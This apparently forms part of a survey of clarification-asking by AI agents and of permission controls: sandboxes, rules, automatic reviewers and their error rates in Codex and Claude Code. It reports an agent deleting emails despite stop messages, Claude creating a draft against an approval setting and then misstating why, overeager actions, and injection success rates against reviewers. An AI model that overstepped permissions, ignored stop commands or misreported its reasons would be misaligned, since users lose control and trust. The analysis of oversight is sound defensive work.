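Tool calls suit this kind of calculation because they consist of separate parameters. A delete command might have parameters for location (local or remote), age limit and name pattern, and an agent can work out what it would gain by knowing each. Suri and colleagues (2026) take this approach, according to Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They calculate the expected value of perfect information about tool parameters, meaning the most that a fully reliable answer could be worth. They also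 distinguish uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's own predictions, and a user can clear up only the first.

### Looking it up first

Sometimes the answer to an agent's question is already written down. A repository's contribution guide may define which branches count as stale, or an earlier conversation may record that a server is off limits. Searching spares the user an interruption, but it takes time and may find nothing.

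Wang and colleagues model this choice for agents that can search, ask, or continue with other parts of the task. In their notation $p$ is no longer the probability that the user wants something. It is the probability that the records contain the missing fact, and $\alpha$ is the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

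$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

The denominator is the probability of $k$ failures in a row, either because the fact isn't in the records or because every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, that the first $k$ searches missed it and that the next one succeeds. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success, the second 0.21 and the third 0.14. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

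Consider an agent that has finished everything else, has already asked its question, and is waiting for a person who happens to be away. It gains from one more search if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of the person's time in answering, $w$ the cost of each period of delay, and $a$ the chance that the person is available in any period. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent should give up after five failures.

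When the agent should first send the question depends mainly on the penalty for a notification. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. When the penalty is low, the agent does best to ask immediately and keep searching while it waits.

### Asking early when there is other work to do

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask right away when it has plenty left to do. In their running example, agents buy supplies for a manager, and one of them doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate what each supplier would charge, it should ask now and calculate while it waits. If it has nothing left to do, waiting would waste its time, so it should check earlier orders before asking.

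They work this out for a task in which a single search settles whether the records hold the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The manager is available half the time. Delay, notification and answering each have a cost of 1, and a search has a cost of 0.1. If the agent has no other work, it searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer in half of all cases. If it has one unit of other work, it asks immediately and searches only if the manager is away, and the manager answers in three quarters of cases. This policy has the lowest total cost even though the manager answers more often.

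The result depends on whether the agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent in this example would do better to search first. Allowing withdrawal cuts the average cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the manager answers more questions. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

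An agent loses both advantages if its harness pauses it for every question, as Claude Code's does. It can't work on the local branches while the user thinks about the remote ones, and it can't withdraw the question if it finds the contribution guide. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to look for ways to ask without stopping. This model gives a reason for that advice, but Claude can follow it only if the software lets it keep working after it asks.

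### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once, so each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that the best order for answering the questions depends on what else is waiting. No method that scores each question only by its own urgency and the chance of finding its answer in the records, and has the person answer the highest score first, is therefore always optimal.

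The example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding its answer. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
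| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two tasks, the person should answer A first, since B can wait. Once C joins the queue, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. It is then better to answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone could produce both orders.

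An exact solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving every task alone and every pair of tasks together, then giving each pair a penalty for the delay caused by sharing a person. If the person is available half the time and two stalled tasks lose 4 and 1 units per period, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so it loses 2 more units because of sharing.

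They tested this policy on 864 synthetic workloads of three or four tasks, with search results and the person's availability drawn at random from the model itself. Its average costs were 18 per cent lower than those of always asking, 29 per cent lower than those of searching once and then asking, and 31 per cent lower than those of asking in random order. Those rules are easy to beat, and the saving was only 1.1 per cent against a policy that weighs searching and asking sensibly for each task but ignores the queue. At this scale, then, most of the benefit comes from combining the two well within each task. The queue matters more in larger workloads, and in simulations the saving against the same policy grew from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48.

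A second test used language models as the purchasing agents and a script as the manager. When searches were expensive, pricing the queue saved 11.2 per cent on average if the manager was rarely available, but nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2 per cent figure is an average over only ten workloads, and the results varied widely among them.

The model assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, which is true of few real agents. The agent that deletes branches can always guess, so an account of when to ask would have to weigh asking against the damage a wrong guess would do and the work of repairing it. Horvitz's rule includes that comparison but has no queue or search.

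### Which missing facts matter

Whether a question is useful also depends on whether the missing fact affects the result and whether the user knows it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both using 500 real bug reports from a coding benchmark. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out certain kinds of information, and gave a sample of 700 rewrites to a coding agent. The agent succeeded on 23.7 per cent of the rewrites, compared with 43.8 per cent when it had the full reports.

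Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much each kind of information contributed using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several factors. Details of the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, scored highest (0.183), followed by hints about how to fix the problem (0.098) and descriptions of the correct behaviour (0.057). This makes sense, since an error message often names the faulty file. But the margins of error overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a tendency.

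The paper also argues that reporters most often omit less important details, but its text and table disagree about what they omit most. The text says it is the correct behaviour, missing from 65 per cent of vague reports, while the table gives that figure for error details. If the table is right, reporters most often leave out the information agents need most.

A question can also ask for something important that the user has no way of knowing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't, with GPT-5 as the judge. Answerable questions tended to:

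- request something the user could copy and share, such as an error trace
- ask for an exact value, such as which version of Python was installed
- cover as little as possible, such as a ten-line example
- name a step the user could carry out, such as running a test and pasting the output

Users are unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run, even if the agent is trying to find it out. For the branches, "Which of these did you create?" is probably a better question than "Which of these are safe to delete?" because the user can answer it from memory instead of having to solve the agent's problem.

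Asking more questions did not reliably help agents, as success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The best question-writing model in the study scored 37 per cent on answerability. A real user might know things that the report leaves out, so the figure is only a rough guide to what people could answer.

### When an answer still helps

An answer can arrive too late. If an agent has spent thirty steps building a report for calendar quarters, learning that the user meant fiscal quarters mostly means starting again. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time $t$:

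$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

$C(t)$ is the share of the agent's steps so far that depend on the missing fact. Independent work in Wang and colleagues' model has $C = 0$ by definition, so an agent can keep doing it without making its question less useful.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it partway through the run, in a message written as though the user had just remembered it. The agents could not ask for it, so the experiment measures the value of the answer separately from skill at asking. Across more than 6,000 runs with four models, they supplied the information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the model needed when it had the full instructions.

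The clearest results come from a benchmark of short tool-using tasks. The figures are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

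The abstract overstates these results. According to the abstract, answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10 per cent of the run, but at 30 per cent they still provide about a quarter of the earlier benefit. The abstract also describes answers about data as useful until halfway, but the gain at that point is only 0.03. Some of these averages are based on few tasks, so differences that small may be noise.

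Agents did worse when they received information about data late than when they never received it, perhaps because they tried to rework a nearly finished result. This doesn't hold for every kind of information, though the abstract suggests it does. On a set of code-repair tasks with a missing rule or limit, the success rate was 0.56 without the information, 0.81 when it came 10 per cent of the way through and 0.68 when it came 90 per cent of the way through. An agent that realises late that it doesn't know a rule should usually still ask.

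In 300 further sessions, models could ask a simulated user questions. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 per cent, by which point an answer about the goal has lost most of its value. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. For a deletion, such as that of the remote branches, a question keeps its full value until the command runs and has almost none afterwards. An agent that asks just before running the command therefore loses little, provided its earlier work didn't depend on the answer.

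### Training agents to ask

Models can learn to ask better questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions before a coding agent starts work. The training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, answerable by the user and not already answered in the report, and that asked for the kinds of information with the highest Shapley values. The agent solved 22.4 per cent of 250 problems from vague reports alone, and 41.6 per cent from the full reports. With the vague reports, it solved 35.6 per cent when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and 36.8 per cent when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0.

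The difference in success is only three reports, so the main gain is in asking fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 per cent, barely better than not asking. Unanswerable questions added text to the agent's instructions but no information.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains a question-answering model called CIGAsk with one reward for asking useful questions and another for asking only when the query is ambiguous. The first is the increase in the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer when given the user's reply. The second adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one, and gives nothing for correctly not asking.

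On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of clear ones. The underlying model, only prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked for it on 33 per cent of ambiguous queries and 41 per cent of clear ones, so it asked more often when it didn't need to. When training left out the reward for when to ask, the model asked on only 17 per cent of ambiguous queries. When training left out the reward for useful replies, the model still asked on 76 per cent of these, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

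Still, 26 per cent is a lot when most queries are clear. About 16 per cent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate roughly six in ten of the model's questions would be unnecessary. The training also requires every query to be labelled as ambiguous or clear, and Li and colleagues trained each version only once. The agents in this study used no tools, so a needless question added a turn of conversation and a wrong guess led to a wrong answer, neither of which is comparable to deleting a branch.

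Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for agents that do call tools. They trained a small model to look at the result of each tool call in simulated customer service and decide whether to ask the customer a question. The model earned a reward if the exchange raised the probability it assigned to the customer's true goal, and nothing if it did not ask. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0 per cent.

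Most of the improvement came from 50 airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks. Deng and colleagues also gave one of the agents the customer's full intent at the outset. It succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 15.4 per cent without questions, so missing information explained few of its failures. When they rewarded this agent for the quality of its questions, as judged by another language model, it did worse than when it didn't ask at all, so questions can evidently read well without being useful.

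Many developers can't train the models they use because they can reach them only through a company's interface. For them, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a prompt that makes the agent rate, at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about what the user requested. If the uncertainty rating passes a set threshold, the agent asks the user a question. An agent shopping for "a shirt" may be unsure because dozens of shirts match or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size is a reason to ask.

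Matsnev tested the prompt with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing a detail. On the household tasks, the prompt raised the average score for asking in the right cases by 73 per cent over a prompt with a single confidence number, and by 36 per cent over one that also included past confidence reports. The score combines the share of vague tasks on which the model asked a question with the share of its questions that were warranted, so it doesn't measure how much the answers helped.

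### Acting on bad estimates

All of these rules depend on probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome is, and an agent may misjudge both. Matsnev notes that research on agents repeatedly finds them overconfident. In the branch example, suppose an agent puts $p$ at 0.97 when users in such cases want the deletion only 85 per cent of the time. The agent acts, which is worth 2.5, although asking would have been worth 6.65. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, putting $p$ at 0.90 when it is really 0.97, asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.77.

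The burden a question places on the user is no easier to estimate. In the experiments by Gulati, Vijayvargiya, Li, Deng and their colleagues, a language model or a prepared message stands in for the user. It replies at once and never tires, so the results measure how much an answer helps with the task but provide little evidence of how much the interruption burdens a person. A designer who relied on them alone would underestimate that burden and build an agent that asks too often.

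However, rough estimates are often good enough. With the original pay-offs, asking is best anywhere between 0.11 and 0.95, so an agent that wavers between 0.4 and 0.8 should ask. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with wrong inputs. They halved or inflated the chance that the records held the answer, understated how well searches worked, and set the person's availability 0.2 too high or too low. The policy's average cost was at most 0.74 per cent above the optimum, though its cost in one workload was 10.3 per cent above. When availability was set too low, the simpler policy that ignores the queue did better. The model's structure was correct in all these tests, but it may not be in practice.

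Horvitz's more practical alternative is to let designers or users set the thresholds directly, so the agent doesn't need to calculate expected values. LookOut let users enter two probabilities, a lower one above which it should ask and a higher one above which it should act. A user who considers mistakes very serious can set the higher threshold at 0.99 without having to put a number on how serious they are. LookOut also refined its estimates by observing which messages led the user to open the calendar, and a coding agent could similarly learn from which requests a user approves or refuses.

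Even with a well-chosen threshold, the agent has to estimate $p$, and its estimate may be worst when it has misunderstood the request. For example, an agent may take "old branches" to mean the ones on the server and never consider the local ones. With no other reading in mind, it may put $p$ near 1 and delete the server branches. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would not prevent this, but requiring approval for every deletion on a shared server would, because that rule depends on the command rather than the agent's estimate.

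## Choosing which actions need a permission prompt

If every deletion on a shared server requires approval, the agent doesn't decide whether to ask, but somebody still has to choose which commands need approval. Requiring it for too few lets the agent delete things the user wanted to keep, while requiring it for too many leaves the user approving harmless commands for hours.

Coding agents therefore prompt the user only about actions that other controls haven't already allowed or blocked. A sandbox lets the agent do some things freely, and standing rules allow or forbid others. In some settings, an automatic reviewer then judges the remaining actions before any reach the user.

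In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the setup.

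### What the sandbox lets through

Codex lets users set the sandbox and the approval policy separately. OpenAI lists three common policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under "never" it doesn't ask at all. As OpenAI documented them in May 2026, the combinations treat a command that deletes remote branches quite differently:

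| Sandbox | Approval policy | The delete command |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On-request | Codex asks, as it would before any edit |
| Project folder writable | On-request | Codex asks, because the command needs the network |
| Project folder writable | Untrusted | Codex asks, as it would before any command that changes something |
| Project folder writable | Never | The sandbox blocks the command, and Codex does what it can without it |
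| None (full access) | Never | The command runs |

An agent that never asks for permission can still be cautious if its access is limited. For example, it can't change remote branches if it can't reach the server. Combining "never" with full access is risky, and OpenAI does not recommend it.

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits also apply to programs that a command starts, including one the agent has just written. But a sandbox restricts commands only by what they can access, which is a poor guide to harm. The agent can overwrite uncommitted work in the project folder without a prompt, but it needs approval to fetch a public web page. OpenAI recommends the read-only setting for folders without version control, presumably because edits there are harder to undo.

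### Standing rules

Standing rules can loosen or tighten the sandbox's restrictions. According to OpenAI, a rule in Codex can allow, prompt for or forbid commands that begin with particular words. Example rules from OpenAI's own setup (OpenAI, 2026) let the agent read proposed code changes and inspect a computing cluster without approval. The company's network policy blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators can also set limits that users cannot override.

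How much of a command a rule specifies greatly affects what the agent can do without a prompt. A rule that allows "cargo test" lets the agent run a project's tests, while one that allows every command beginning with "python" lets it run any Python program, including one that deletes every branch on the server. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises against such broad rules, though many users write them to avoid prompts. Claude Code ignores broad rules while its automatic reviewer is active but still applies narrow ones.

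Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic, a deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode, and an ask rule produces a prompt even when the automatic reviewer would otherwise decide. Deleting a remote branch is a form of "push", the command that sends changes to a server, so a team with an ask rule on pushing would be prompted before each such deletion. The team would also be prompted before every ordinary push, and it would miss a deletion the agent made through the hosting service's own tools, because the rule matches the command as written.

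Anthropic excludes a few actions from what allow rules can approve. No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the whole file system. Allow rules also can't approve in advance any edits to the repository's internal records or to Claude Code's own settings, where an agent could otherwise change its own permissions and get around every other rule.

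### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code combines these choices into six permission modes. A mode sets what happens to actions that no rule has settled:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The remote deletion, if no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user gets a prompt |
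| Plan | Reading and exploring, without edits to the source | The agent should only propose it, and a prompt or the reviewer normally stands behind that instruction |
| Auto | Reading, editing in the working folder, and whatever the reviewer approves | The reviewer decides |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code denies it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | It runs |

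The name of a permission mode can be misleading. "Accept edits" also lets the agent run the command that deletes files in the working folder without a prompt. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who prefer to check changes afterwards, which works if version control has recorded the edit, but not if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

When users approve a plan, they also choose how often the agent will ask for their approval afterwards. The approval menu lets them start the work in auto mode or approve each edit themselves. A user who accepts a plan with the line "remove stale branches" may therefore, with the same keystroke, leave approval of the actual deletions to the reviewer.

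Even bypass mode prompts the user before deleting the home directory. A recent version has a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that turns this prompt off.

### Browsers, screens and connected accounts

Permission rules are harder to write for an agent that operates a screen. A rule can look for the word "delete" in a command, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and whether it buys something depends on what the button there does. One solution is to ask for permission to use the whole application. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex users have to approve each app before the agent can operate it, even if automatic review is on. With automatic review on, requests to open a new website in the agent's browser go to the reviewer.

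Approving an app is a much larger decision than approving a click. Someone who lets the agent use their email program has not agreed to every message it might send. Google's labels are finer-grained because they apply to individual clicks, but the developer's application has to enforce them. At a login page, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent asked the user to take over the browser rather than approve anything.

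Purchases and messages are easier to catch when the agent goes through a tool connected to the user's account, because the tool's maker can label what it does. Codex can ask before using a connected app labelled as having side effects, and it always asks if the action is labelled destructive. In Claude Code, a tool's maker can require the user's own confirmation, which neither an allow rule nor the reviewer can replace. Both protections depend on the maker labelling the tool correctly. If a shop didn't label its checkout tool as spending money, purchases through it would bypass both protections, even if no one intended that.

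Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using test accounts. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

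Permissions can also remain active after the user wants to withdraw them. Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder and could not find a way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without access, but when they reopened an old session, it could still use the folder.

### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so the model can keep working, and her instruction was lost.

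The agent began deleting emails. It kept going while Yue sent it four messages from her phone over about three minutes, the first asking what was going on and the last saying "STOP OPENCLAW". It stopped only when she ran to her computer and killed the processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

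Yue told the story herself, with screenshots of the exchange, and compaction is her own explanation. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". It's an easy mistake to make, though, because a trial on a small inbox can't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations.

Yue had asked the model to do what a permission prompt does. Her instruction was a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only while that sentence remained there and the model applied it correctly every time. If the harness had held back every delete command until she approved it, losing the sentence would have made no difference, because the harness's check doesn't depend on the conversation. Her later messages also relied on the model to obey, but killing the processes worked because it stopped the agent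 whether or not the model followed instructions.

Instructions are still useful because they can express conditions that no command pattern captures, such as "wait until I've reviewed it before deploying". If the user says "don't push", Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it has passed. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it here too, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

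A setting that appears to require approval may not enforce it. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. Asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. The log is stronger evidence than Claude's account of its own behaviour, and the researchers reproduced the result on at least three occasions in June and July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the menu offered no stricter setting short of blocking the action, so users could not require a permission prompt every time.

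### What an automatic reviewer reads

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something, and removes the results of tool calls because a file or web page might contain planted instructions.

If the agent looks up a job number and then tries to cancel that job, a reviewer that can't see tool results can't tell whether the number came from the lookup or the agent made it up. But when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorised. With tool calls alone, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions of the combinations Anthropic tried, but it blocked things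 that the user had plainly asked for.

Codex's reviewer sees more than Claude Code's. OpenAI gives it the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action awaiting approval, withholding only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the branch example, it could see the list that the agent had retrieved and perhaps check a few dates, whereas Claude Code's reviewer would see a vague request followed by a delete command. Codex's reviewer is therefore better able to approve a correct deletion, but the extra material could also mislead it.

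Codex and Claude Code also differ in how much they review. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise need approval, mostly because they leave the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer checks most shell commands and network requests, but not file reads or ordinary edits in the project.

### What it blocks

OpenAI's reviewer policy grades actions by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical ones never run. Anthropic instead starts from a long list of things to block. It includes:

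- deploying to production
- mass deletion in cloud storage
- sending secrets or sensitive data to outside services
- merging a code change that no human has approved
- removing something with lasting contents that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name

Old remote branches seem to fit the last description. Pushing to any branch of the current repository, by contrast, is normally fine.

Under Anthropic's rules, the user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but a general remark isn't enough. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history on the server, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one. A careful colleague would want similar details before deleting anything, such as which branches to delete and whether to delete them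 on the server.

Some blocks in auto mode stay in place whatever the user says. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that to send code or secrets to an outside destination, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### After a denial

Codex's reviewer, like Claude Code's, sends a denial back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route. In Claude Code the user also gets a notification, and can approve the blocked action from a list so that the agent may retry it. When repeated denials reach the limit of three in a row or twenty in total, permission prompts return, and approving the next one switches auto mode back on. (With nobody present, current versions leave the action undone and let the agent keep working, where earlier ones ended the run.)

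Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

The reviewer's rate of false alarms helps explain the thresholds. Anthropic measured that Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to collect twenty wrong blocks. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly blocks three given harmless actions in a row is about one in 16 million. Three denials in a row are therefore almost never due to chance. The agent may be repeatedly trying to do something it shouldn't, or the reviewer may lack the information that an unfamiliar server belongs to the user's company, which Anthropic says is the usual cause. A person can tell these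 apart in seconds, so this is a good time to ask.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no, and only if it objects does the model reason through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

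| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The fast filter alone would block about one harmless action in twelve, which would bring back many of the interruptions that automatic review is supposed to prevent.

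The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. At the time, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted something that only resembled consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took that to cover a force push. A better description of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer, like the agent, has to work out how much a short instruction authorises.

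OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of invented overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of invented cases in which planted text had misdirected the agent. They also report that it approves about 99 per cent of real requests, but this measures convenience. We can't tell whether the 713 approvals in their snapshot were right without knowing how many a careful user would have refused.

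For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure how often planted instructions succeeded against both products. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of this difference comes from the underlying models, not the reviewers. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so a reviewer had almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure without a reviewer was 19.03 per cent, so Codex's reviewer stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. By the time Anthropic published the comparison, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer.

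### The change of default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. By late November its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283. Users who have set another default generally keep it, administrators can turn auto mode off, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. As of May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user unless someone turned on automatic review.

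Anthropic argues that the reviewer does better than users do in practice, citing an experiment in which it caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. It is plausible that auto mode is safer, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own modes, so people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

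The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who had never opened the settings used to get a prompt before such a change, but now they have to know about this advice and switch modes to get one.

Auto mode, the new default, also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a set of saved instructions explicitly relies on them. But a reviewer can't supply missing facts. If the agent guesses that "old" means six months rather than a year, the reviewer can block the resulting command or let it run, but it can't tell the agent which the user meant.

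### Rules that users write in advance

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents mostly offer a choice between constant prompts and a reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. They surveyed 21 research proposals for alternatives. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, eleven express permissions in a formally precise way, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial products do.

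Plain-language rules about consequences seem a promising compromise. A user might never understand a tool's technical name but can easily say whether an agent may spend money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

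Participants in one group approved each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
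|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and "allow" rules let the other 15 through.

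The high approval rate could partly reflect who got asked, since people who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even counting the automatic blocks, about 60 per cent of unrequested actions ran among people who wrote rules, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about every action. Yan doesn't establish why, but people who have just written rules may assume that any action they're still asked about has passed some kind of check.

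No task required reading private information, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked two intrusions without blocking any required action. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and "ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what the agent will try to do. In other categories, "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

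The study is limited because it took only about 11 minutes, nothing real was at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The result held up in the original random sample, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable. Unlike the products above, the model in the automatic condition could not block anything. It passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so every refusal in that group came from a person.

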